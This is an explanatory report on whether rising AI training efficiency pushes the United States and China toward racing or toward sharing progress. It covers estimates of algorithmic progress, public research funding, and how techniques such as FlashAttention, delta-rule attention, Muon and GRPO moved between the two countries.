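# Do efficiency gains in AI training lead rival states to race or to share progress?

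## What is a gain in training efficiency, and what would count as racing or sharing?

Training efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of performance. By most estimates it has improved several-fold a year since the early 2010s, through better model designs, training methods and data. Developers in many countries benefit, but the consequences are largest between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A more efficient training method could lead their governments to compete harder, but it could also pass from one country to the other as ordinary technical knowledge.

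### Compute, chips and algorithms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. To train a language model, a computer runs through trillions of short pieces of text, called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The calculation this takes is called compute, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of training compute, also used in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus takes about 6.3e24 FLOP, which is 63 followed by 23 zeros. The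 largest training runs have probably passed 1e26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A training run becomes cheaper when chips deliver more operations per dollar or when the developer needs fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as p = f_a(f_h(i)). The hardware (f_h) determines how many operations an investment of i dollars buys, and the algorithms (f_a) determine the performance p that those operations yield. Their example is a program that sorts photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In that period, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the necessary compute about every nine months. Over four years, that is a factor of 4 from hardware and a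 factor of 40 from algorithms, which together account for most of the 200-fold fall in cost.

The difference matters to rival states because they can stop chips at the border, while a training method can spread through research papers, published code or engineers who know it.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express an improvement in training method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as f(C), where a result that takes compute C with the old method takes C/f(C) with the new one. The gain depends on C because some methods cut compute by a larger factor in large runs than in small ones.

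Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer made training 7.2 times more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At the central estimate, an older design would need 7.2e25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1e25 FLOP.

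Gains from several methods do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one at a time, they measured a 7.9-fold total gain, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. A developer that announces several savings has therefore probably saved less in total than multiplying them would suggest.

Yearly efficiency gains compound. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 9e24 FLOP today will need 3e24 in one year and 1e24 in two. A developer that still uses 9e24 FLOP in two years will get a model that would take 8.1e25 FLOP to train with today's methods. The same gain therefore reduces the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and improves the model that a fixed amount of compute can produce, which they call the performance effect.

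### How fast efficiency has risen

The best-known estimate is that training efficiency grows about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same bodies of text. They fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its parameters and training tokens, and added terms that let each parameter and token count for more over time. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

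Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests of 179 models into a single capability score. Within a family of models that share one training recipe, it models the score as k × log(compute) + b, where k is how much the score rises with log(compute) and b is the quality of the method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, which gives a yearly gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k, and only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate it. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50.

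The highest figures are for catch-up progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest training run that had yet reached each of a series of capability levels. The size of that run fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, with weights that the author chose by judgement. His overall guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

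That spread has several causes, and a large one is whether an estimate tracks developers catching up or the best models improving. A developer catching up can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. Catch-up figures also include post-training, the later stage in which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions or reason at length. These figures are the right measure of how soon a rival can reproduce today's best model, but a much weaker guide to how fast the best models themselves improve.

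Nobody observes efficiency directly, so it has to be inferred. The usual procedure is to take the growth in capability, subtract what extra compute explains, and count the remainder as progress, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens to the way economists measure productivity. Any mistake about the value of compute ends up in the remainder, and mistakes are likely because developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time. The choice of test also affects the estimate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithmic gains look small, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes them look enormous. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for single capability levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic in the comments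 called this range a sign that the method was unreliable and added that later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, though he still thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

Experiments give lower estimates than surveys of published models. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without certain innovations and extrapolated to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. They also found that the estimate depends on the baseline. The same series of recent models shows a gain of 63% a year when compared with a pre-transformer design, but none when compared with an ordinary transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year. At their largest scale, better data had produced a 12.0-fold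 gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, about ten million times less than the largest commercial runs, so they may have missed gains that appear only at larger scales.

Anson Ho, first author on both Epoch papers, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess is about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with a range of 2 to 50. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "several-fold a year". This uncertainty matters because a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and full access to new methods would reach the leader's present level in just over two years at threefold a year, but in ten months at 16-fold. The rate also matters to governments that regulate by compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3 to 60, points out that a government that monitors training runs above some threshold would have to keep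 lowering it.

### Training costs and running costs

A developer pays for training once per model and for running the model (inference) every time someone uses it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a fall of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT. That is about 17-fold a year, but it doesn't measure training efficiency, because cheaper chips and price competition also lower running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic part of the fall at 3.22-fold a year, after adjusting for hardware and counting only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This is close to the threefold estimate for training, but it doesn't confirm that estimate, because it measures running costs.

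Developers can trade training costs against running costs. A small model that reads far more text than its size calls for is expensive to train and cheap to run, and Patel and Han report that leading developers train this way on purpose. Reasoning models involve the opposite trade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but with much higher running costs. Readers of a headline about "cheap AI" from either country therefore need to check which cost fell.

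### Why the United States and China

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of these chips to China. China's own chip industry, led by Huawei, uses less advanced manufacturing equipment. The gap between the two countries is smaller in AI models. Of the ten major developers that Mertens and colleagues examine individually, seven are American and three are Chinese (DeepSeek, 01.AI and Alibaba's Qwen group).

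### Shared or kept, harder or not

Whether a more efficient training technique also improves systems in the other country is a separate question from whether it makes the states compete harder.

| | The states compete no harder | The states compete harder |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge shared | Common progress. The same techniques improve models in both countries, and spending follows ordinary demand. | Racing on common knowledge. Both countries use the same techniques, and each spends more or takes less care because the other is advancing. |
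| Knowledge kept | Separate development. Each country finds its own savings and sets its own pace. | A closed race. Each country guards its methods and speeds up for fear of what the other has. |

Sharing and racing can easily occur together, though people often talk as if they excluded each other, which would leave only two of these four cells. A technique that both sides hold lets each get more out of every chip, which can make it more worthwhile to buy more chips. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier (among the most capable models of the day) to training compute, and suggest that this helps explain the rush to build data centres. If so, two countries could publish every method they have and still compete fiercely over hardware.

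Progress is shared in this sense whenever a Chinese laboratory learns from an American paper, or an American laboratory from a Chinese open-weight model, whether or not either government wanted it. The most direct evidence is a named technique that was published in one country on a known date and later used in the other country's code or technical reports. Statistics on efficiency are weaker evidence. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. But "shared" in their equation means that models released later did better on average, whoever made them, and the same pattern would appear if developers had each found the same trick independently. If one country's developers persistently needed several times more compute than the other's to get the same result at the same date, that would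 be evidence that knowledge stays within a country. Such a comparison needs many models from each country, because even after Mertens and colleagues adjust for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Racing means raising speed or spending, or lowering caution, because a rival is advancing or seems about to. Rapid growth alone doesn't show that a rival is the cause. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but demand from paying customers could explain growth of that kind. Better evidence would be a budget that departs from an earlier plan soon after a rival's efficiency result, an official document that gives the rival's advance as the reason for a change in plans, or a developer that shortens its safety tests to release first.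 Plans that stay the same after such a result would count against racing. Public statements deserve some suspicion, since companies that want subsidies or lighter rules have reason to mention China, or America, whether or not the rival changed their plans.

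## How much of the progress do governments pay for?

Governments pay for a small part of the research behind efficient training, and companies pay for most of the rest. The publicly funded research still matters to the rivalry because universities publish their findings, which developers in both countries can use.

### American research budgets

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most non-medical sciences, is the main American funder of university computer science. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), a society of biomedical engineers. The NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) puts its AI spending at $965 million in fiscal 2025 and asks for $655 million in 2027, a cut of about a third. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) puts the proposed cut to the whole agency at 54.7%. Congress refused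 a cut of similar size the year before, so the request is a poor guide to what the NSF will spend. Only some of the AI money goes to training methods, since the same budget line covers robotics, education, test beds and the use of AI in farming and health.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, has a budget of roughly $4 billion a year for all fields. In 2019 it joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in a programme called Real-Time Machine Learning. The NSF invited proposals for hardware and algorithms that could learn from streaming data using little energy. Route Fifty's *Machine learning on the fly* (2019) explained that the two agencies ran separate competitions and that the NSF picked its own winners. One of those NSF grants later helped to pay for FlashAttention, described below.

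The US Department of Energy owns many of the country's largest scientific computers. Its best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, would link its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data into one platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department announced over $320 million for the mission in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and has since opened a competition for another $293 million to research teams, FedScoop reported. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for a new office to run the mission, mostly to acquire and operate AI supercomputers. The money would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's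 FY27 Budget Request*. The department's Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, so the department's science programmes together would gain only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that administration officials present Genesis as part of the competition with China. But its purpose is to apply AI to physics, energy and weapons research. Cheaper training could be a by-product, but it would be a mistake to count the whole budget as money for efficiency.

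Academics also need computers to test their ideas. The NSF's pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives them access to computing, cloud services and data. The NSF wants to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage in 2027. It is also asking for a further $81 million to continue building a large computing facility for all the sciences.

Company budgets are far larger. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The $725 billion is about 750 times what the NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2025, but this ratio exaggerates the gap in research spending, because most of the money buys chips and buildings, much of it to serve customers, while a grant mostly pays salaries. Company spending on research compute is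 a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, roughly five times the NSF's AI spending the following year.

### Chinese laboratories and subsidised compute

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the NSF's counterpart, had about 36 billion yuan ($5 billion) for all fields in 2024. China's central government budgeted 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) for science and technology in 2025. Neither total shows how much went to AI, and city governments add their own money.

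Much of China's public AI research takes place in state-backed laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, when few Chinese companies were training large language models. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a large cluster of Huawei chips. In 2021 it worked with Huawei to train PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of those chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, publishes the InternLM language models and the InternVL models, which handle images as well as text.

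Local governments also subsidise compute directly. Some cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for rented chips, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of these in July 2025. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Such subsidies lower the price of compute but don't raise training efficiency.

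The state probably pays for a much larger share of hardware in China than in the United States. Bank of America analysts forecast in mid-2025 that Chinese AI capital spending would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion of it from government. The forecast doesn't show who pays for better methods. The Chinese developers best known for efficient models are companies. Alibaba pays for Qwen, a hedge fund founded DeepSeek, and private investors back Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

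### FlashAttention: federal grants and a faster transformer

National budgets can't show which gains public money produced. The acknowledgements in technical papers are better evidence, because researchers must usually name their funders there.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer weighs every token against the others. A text of N tokens produces a table of N × N scores, or about a million scores for 1,024 tokens, and a model needs many such tables. Nvidia's A100, the AI chip used in the paper, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of the chip's 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. The ordinary method writes the whole table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights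 out and reads them again, so the processors spend much of that time waiting for data.

FlashAttention cuts the table into blocks small enough for the on-chip memory and never writes out the full table. The weights in each row have to add up to 1, which seems to require the whole row at once. Dao and colleagues solve this by keeping two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of exp(score − m). When a new block arrives with its own m′ and ℓ′, the new maximum is M = max(m, m′) and the new sum is exp(m − M)ℓ + exp(m′ − M)ℓ′. The program rescales its partial result in the same way, and the final answer is exact. Training needs the table a second time to work out how to adjust the parameters, and FlashAttention recalculates it block by block instead of storing it.

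In a test on GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time of attention from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the number of operations (FLOP) rose by 13%. FlashAttention lets a chip complete more of its possible operations per second. That helps any developer that is short of chips, but an estimate of training efficiency based on FLOP would miss this gain.

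With FlashAttention, training the smaller GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days, against 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron software and 9.5 with the widely used Hugging Face version. These figures are out of date, since Dao released a better version in 2023 and chips and software have changed, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) still reports a two- to threefold speed-up over standard attention code. Alibaba's Qwen team said in its first technical report, in 2023, that it trained with FlashAttention.

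Dao and colleagues thank the National Institutes of Health, the NSF, the research offices of the US Army and Navy, and a Defense Department fellowship programme. They also thank more than twenty companies, including Intel, Microsoft, Google Cloud and TSMC. None of the named grants was specifically for speeding up language models. One belonged to a biomedical centre at Stanford, and another came from the NSF's half of the Real-Time Machine Learning programme. The acknowledgements don't list amounts, so nobody can calculate the public share from them.

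The idea might have emerged without the grants. Dao and colleagues built on code from Nvidia and thank two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, who had published a related memory-saving method in December 2021. Public money probably brought forward a fast, free implementation, perhaps by a year or so, which is a smaller contribution than the whole speed-up.

### Delta-rule attention: company money and shared authors

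A line of work on cheaper attention for long texts, partly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has gone further into Chinese models. In ordinary attention, the cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size, a matrix S. Each token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. The model adds the pair to the memory,

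S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

and later looks content up by multiplying S by a query. The weakness is that it only ever adds. If a text first puts a meeting on Monday and then moves it to Thursday, the memory holds a mixture of both.

The delta rule corrects the old entry:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ.

Here S_{t−1} k_t is what the memory currently returns for that key, and the bracket is the error. The model removes a fraction β of the error. If β is 1, Thursday replaces Monday, and if β is 0, nothing changes. Engineers have used this rule since 1960, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied it to transformers in Switzerland in 2021, with a grant from the European Research Council. Their version had to process tokens one after another, which leaves much of a modern chip's parallel capacity unused.

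In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed that obstacle by rewriting the chain of updates in a compact form. This lets the chip process a chunk of tokens, usually 64 or 128, in parallel and pass on only the memory at the end of each chunk. They then trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It beat other recent linear designs, and models that mixed delta-rule layers with ordinary attention layers beat a strong transformer. The models were too small to show that the method would work in a commercial model.

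Chinese companies tested that. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, by Songlin Yang of MIT and two Nvidia researchers, also lets the whole memory fade at an adjustable rate. Alibaba used it in three of every four layers of Qwen3-Next in September 2025. A month later Moonshot AI published Kimi Linear, whose memory can fade at a different rate in each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that Kimi Linear becomes Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear needed up to 75% less working memory and ran up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens. These improvements reduce running costs, but the compute-equivalent gain in training was only about 1.16.

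Yang and colleagues name no government grant in their acknowledgements, which thank the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a joint programme of MIT and Google, so the acknowledgements don't suggest another case of American public research in Chinese products. One of the group, Yu Zhang, worked at Soochow University, a public university in China. Zhang and Songlin Yang wrote the free software library that made the method easy to use, and both co-wrote Kimi Linear, according to the reference list of *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026). The technique developed in both countries, partly through the same people, more than it leaked from one to the other. *Complex KDA* (2026), a later study that extends Moonshot's method, had public funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the German research ministry and the European Commission, and used European public supercomputers.

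### A Chinese state-backed model at Nvidia

Public research from China is also used in the United States. In 2024 Nvidia published NVLM, a family of models that read images and text. These models convert images into numbers a language model can use with InternViT-6B, a network of six billion parameters that Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners had trained and released. Nvidia left the network's parameters unchanged and also adopted the laboratory's way of cutting large images into tiles. This spillover from a state-backed Chinese laboratory saved the leading American chip company the cost of training such a network itself. It is a single case, and reusing a finished component is a more limited kind of sharing than adopting a general training method.

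### Why publicly funded research is mostly open

In 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), after officials had worried that the Soviet Union was gaining from American university science. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify work that national security requires it to control. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. Later administrations have confirmed the directive, and American export rules contain a matching exemption for published research.

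A federal agency can't easily pay for a university paper on a faster attention method and keep it from Chinese readers. It would have to classify the project beforehand, and most universities would then refuse the work or move it to a separate laboratory. In a 2022 memorandum, the White House also told agencies to make the papers they fund free to read as soon as they are published, starting no later than the end of 2025.

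Academic careers have the same effect, because researchers get jobs and grants for papers that others cite, and in machine learning a method spreads much faster when its code is free. This is why the MIT work on the delta rule, although companies paid for it, was as open as FlashAttention. Openness depends more on where people do the research than on who funds it. Companies often keep the methods behind their best models secret, and governments can do the same with classified research.

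### The House Select Committee's counts

The House Select Committee on China, a congressional committee with a Republican majority, sees this openness as a weakness and has searched for federally funded papers with Chinese partners. *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) lists more than 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded projects, about 800 of them with Chinese defence entities. *Containment Breach* (2025), the committee's report on the Department of Energy, lists about 4,350 papers and more than 730 awards and contracts. About 2,200 of those papers were linked to China's defence research and industry. Both reports cover June 2023 to June 2025.

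For the Pentagon report, investigators counted papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. About 700 grants, worth more than $2.5 billion in total, supported these papers. One grant can support many papers, perhaps most of them without a Chinese co-author, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on the joint work or whether any money went to China. The energy count is broader because it includes papers that received "research support" from the department, not just papers it funded. The reports cover every field, with an emphasis on nuclear science, aerospace and electronic warfare, and give no total for efficient AI training.

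Universities have disputed the committee's conclusions. After an earlier report in 2024, the University of California, Berkeley replied that its researchers only do work whose results they publish openly. The Georgia Institute of Technology denied that its joint institute in Shenzhen had carried out research or passed on technology. Berkeley's reply addresses the charge of secret transfer but not the committee's broader complaint that American taxpayers help a rival's military even when all the work is public. Working closely with a Chinese partner can also pass on skills that a paper leaves out.

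The committee's method, though, is poorly suited to research on efficient training. FlashAttention had Pentagon funding but no co-author at a Chinese institution, while the MIT paper on the delta rule had a co-author at a Chinese university but no federal grant. Neither would meet the committee's test, whatever its date. Both lines of work still ended up in leading Chinese models, and a ban on federally funded joint papers would not have stopped either one.

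### How far "government-funded gain" fits

FlashAttention can fairly be called a government-funded gain, although the government was not the only funder and did not ask for it. The label fits the delta-rule work badly, and it doesn't fit the largest single gain, the move from older networks to the transformer, at all. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the improvement they could explain to that move, and Google researchers invented the transformer at Google's expense. DeepMind, a Google company, published the 2022 findings on how to balance a model's size against its training data.

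Governments deserve more credit if their share includes training researchers and funding the earlier work that new methods build on. Tri Dao was a doctoral student when he wrote FlashAttention, and fellowships like the one in its acknowledgements help pay for the training of many researchers whom companies later hire. Nearly every method also builds on decades of publicly funded mathematics and computer science. But by this standard almost any modern technology is government-funded, so the standard is too broad and is little help in predicting what next year's grants will produce.

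A cut in the NSF's AI budget would therefore probably not slow the leading developers in either country much in the next year or two. It could reduce the supply of trained researchers later, and it would leave a larger share of new work on efficiency to companies, which are freer to keep it secret.

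## How do efficiency techniques reach the rival country?

The most easily traced efficiency techniques travelled between the United States and China in published papers and free code, with their inventors' consent. Muon, an American method, reached a Chinese developer in about four months, and GRPO, a Chinese method, reached American developers in about a year. Other routes can be faster or carry more information, but outsiders can rarely observe them, and some are illegal.

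The table lists the main routes, with rough speeds. Tacit skill is know-how that people learn by practice and can't easily write down.

| Route | What passes | How fast | Does the originator consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, often with the main settings | Same day to read, months to use at scale | Yes |
| Published code | A working recipe | Days to try, months to adapt to a large cluster | Yes |
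| Open-weight model | A finished capability and the model's design, but not the way its developer trained it | Same day | Yes, within the licence |
| Person who changes employer | Tacit skill | Weeks to months | The old employer usually does not |
| Distillation | Part of a finished capability | Weeks | Only if the terms of use allow it |
| Theft | Whatever is in the files, from notes to a whole model | As soon as the thief has copied them | No |
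| Independent rediscovery | Nothing, or only the news that something works | Months to years | Nobody needs to ask |

### Muon: an American optimiser in Chinese models

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's measured errors into changes to its parameters. For nearly a decade, almost all developers of large models used one called AdamW. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, released an alternative called Muon. He tested it in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. Muon raised the record speed by 35%, and seven researchers used it to set the next twelve records. The contest was a fairly strict test, because anyone who could tune AdamW to do as well could have taken the record back.

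Most of a transformer's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, the weight matrices. At each training step the optimiser works out a change to every matrix. This change is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength, and usually a few strong directions swamp the rest. Muon gives them all nearly the same strength, in four steps:

1. Average the recent changes that the measured errors call for, so that random noise partly cancels out.
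2. Divide the resulting matrix X by its overall size, so that no direction has a strength above 1.
3. Replace X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times.
4. Subtract a small multiple of the result from the weights.

Each round of the third step changes a direction's strength from s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 both become about 0.7. The explanation for why this helps is still partly a guess. Jordan suspects that the weak directions matter for learning even though AdamW barely moves along them. In theory, the extra arithmetic adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Developers still use AdamW for the input and output layers.

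Jordan didn't know whether Muon would work in large training runs. Moonshot AI answered that on 24 February 2025, just over four months after his contest record. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, made two changes. They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so keeps the weights from growing too large in a long run. They also corrected the size of the updates. In an evened-out matrix with m rows and n columns, a typical entry is about 1/√max(m, n), so large matrices get smaller changes per entry than small ones. Moonshot multiplies by 0.2√max(m, n), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 whatever the shape, close to what AdamW produces. With O for the evened-out matrix, the full rule is

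W_t = W_{t−1} − η(0.2√max(m, n) · O_t + λW_{t−1}),

where η sets the size of the step and λ the strength of the weight decay. The correction is small but very practical, since a developer can keep the settings it has already tuned for AdamW.

According to Moonshot AI's *Muon 优化器的首次大规模训练实践* (2025), a Chinese-language post, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The company then used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model and its code.

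### How large the gain really is

Later tests mostly found less than a twofold gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared eleven optimisers, tuning each separately at several model sizes. Muon was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues attribute many twofold claims to weak baselines. In one widely copied recipe, a better learning rate (the η above) alone made AdamW twice as fast. Moonshot also compared the two optimisers only at about 20 training tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues went up to eight times that ratio, where Muon's advantage was smaller.

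If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, little would be left at the frontier. But a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), found that a modified Muon, which holds the overall size of the weight matrices fixed, kept a gain of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters. This gain grew during training. Ordinary Muon again gained about 10%. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a 1.55-fold compute saving for ordinary Muon (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63). *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer needed 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute, which matches Moonshot's result almost exactly.

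*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a much larger test, using models from Nvidia's Nemotron family. A model with 72 billion parameters reached a lower error with Muon than with AdamW, even though each Muon step used twice as many tokens. AdamW became unstable when its tokens per step were doubled too. Using more tokens per step lets more chips work at once, so the run can finish sooner. A shorter run is a different kind of gain from a saving in compute, so the two can't be combined into one number.

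Saving compute does not always save time either. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of small models on a single chip, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests on equal data. But AdamW was ahead on language models when results were compared by elapsed time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time.

A developer with a well-tuned AdamW recipe should probably expect Muon to bring a gain of 1.1 to 1.6 times rather than 2. That is still worth having in a run that costs millions of dollars, and several Chinese companies seem to agree. Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2 in July 2025, nine months after Jordan's record. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that K2 kept Moonshot's factor of 0.2 and that DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, confirmed that it trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with Muon, according to the project behind PyTorch,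 a widely used free software library for training models.

Moonshot's improvement has also reached the United States. The PyTorch library now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's original scaling and Moonshot's, so an American engineer can use the Chinese version by changing one setting. Essential AI, an American start-up, tested Muon on models of up to 4 billion parameters within three months of Moonshot's paper. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), it recommended Muon as a direct replacement for AdamW.

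### GRPO: a Chinese method in American models

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method used in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores need a baseline, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The older standard method, PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, gets its baseline from a second network, called the value model or critic, that predicts how well the model will do. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, and it has to be kept in memory and trained alongside it.

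DeepSeek removed the critic. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published that February, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the main experiment, and the group supplies the baseline. Each answer i with reward r_i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a model writes four answers, and only one is right. The right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

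Without a critic, the developer needs two full copies of the model in memory instead of three, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. These are the model in training and a fixed reference copy that keeps it from drifting too far. But GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, and generating them offsets part of the saving. DeepSeek gives no compute-equivalent gain for this change, but reports that GRPO raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This shows that GRPO works, but not that it beats PPO.

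DeepSeek used GRPO again for the far larger model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and then for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. American developers followed within weeks. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, replaced PPO with GRPO in its Tülu 3.1 model in February 2025, twelve months after DeepSeek first published the method. Microsoft used it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Nvidia for Llama-Nemotron Ultra that spring, about fourteen months after publication.

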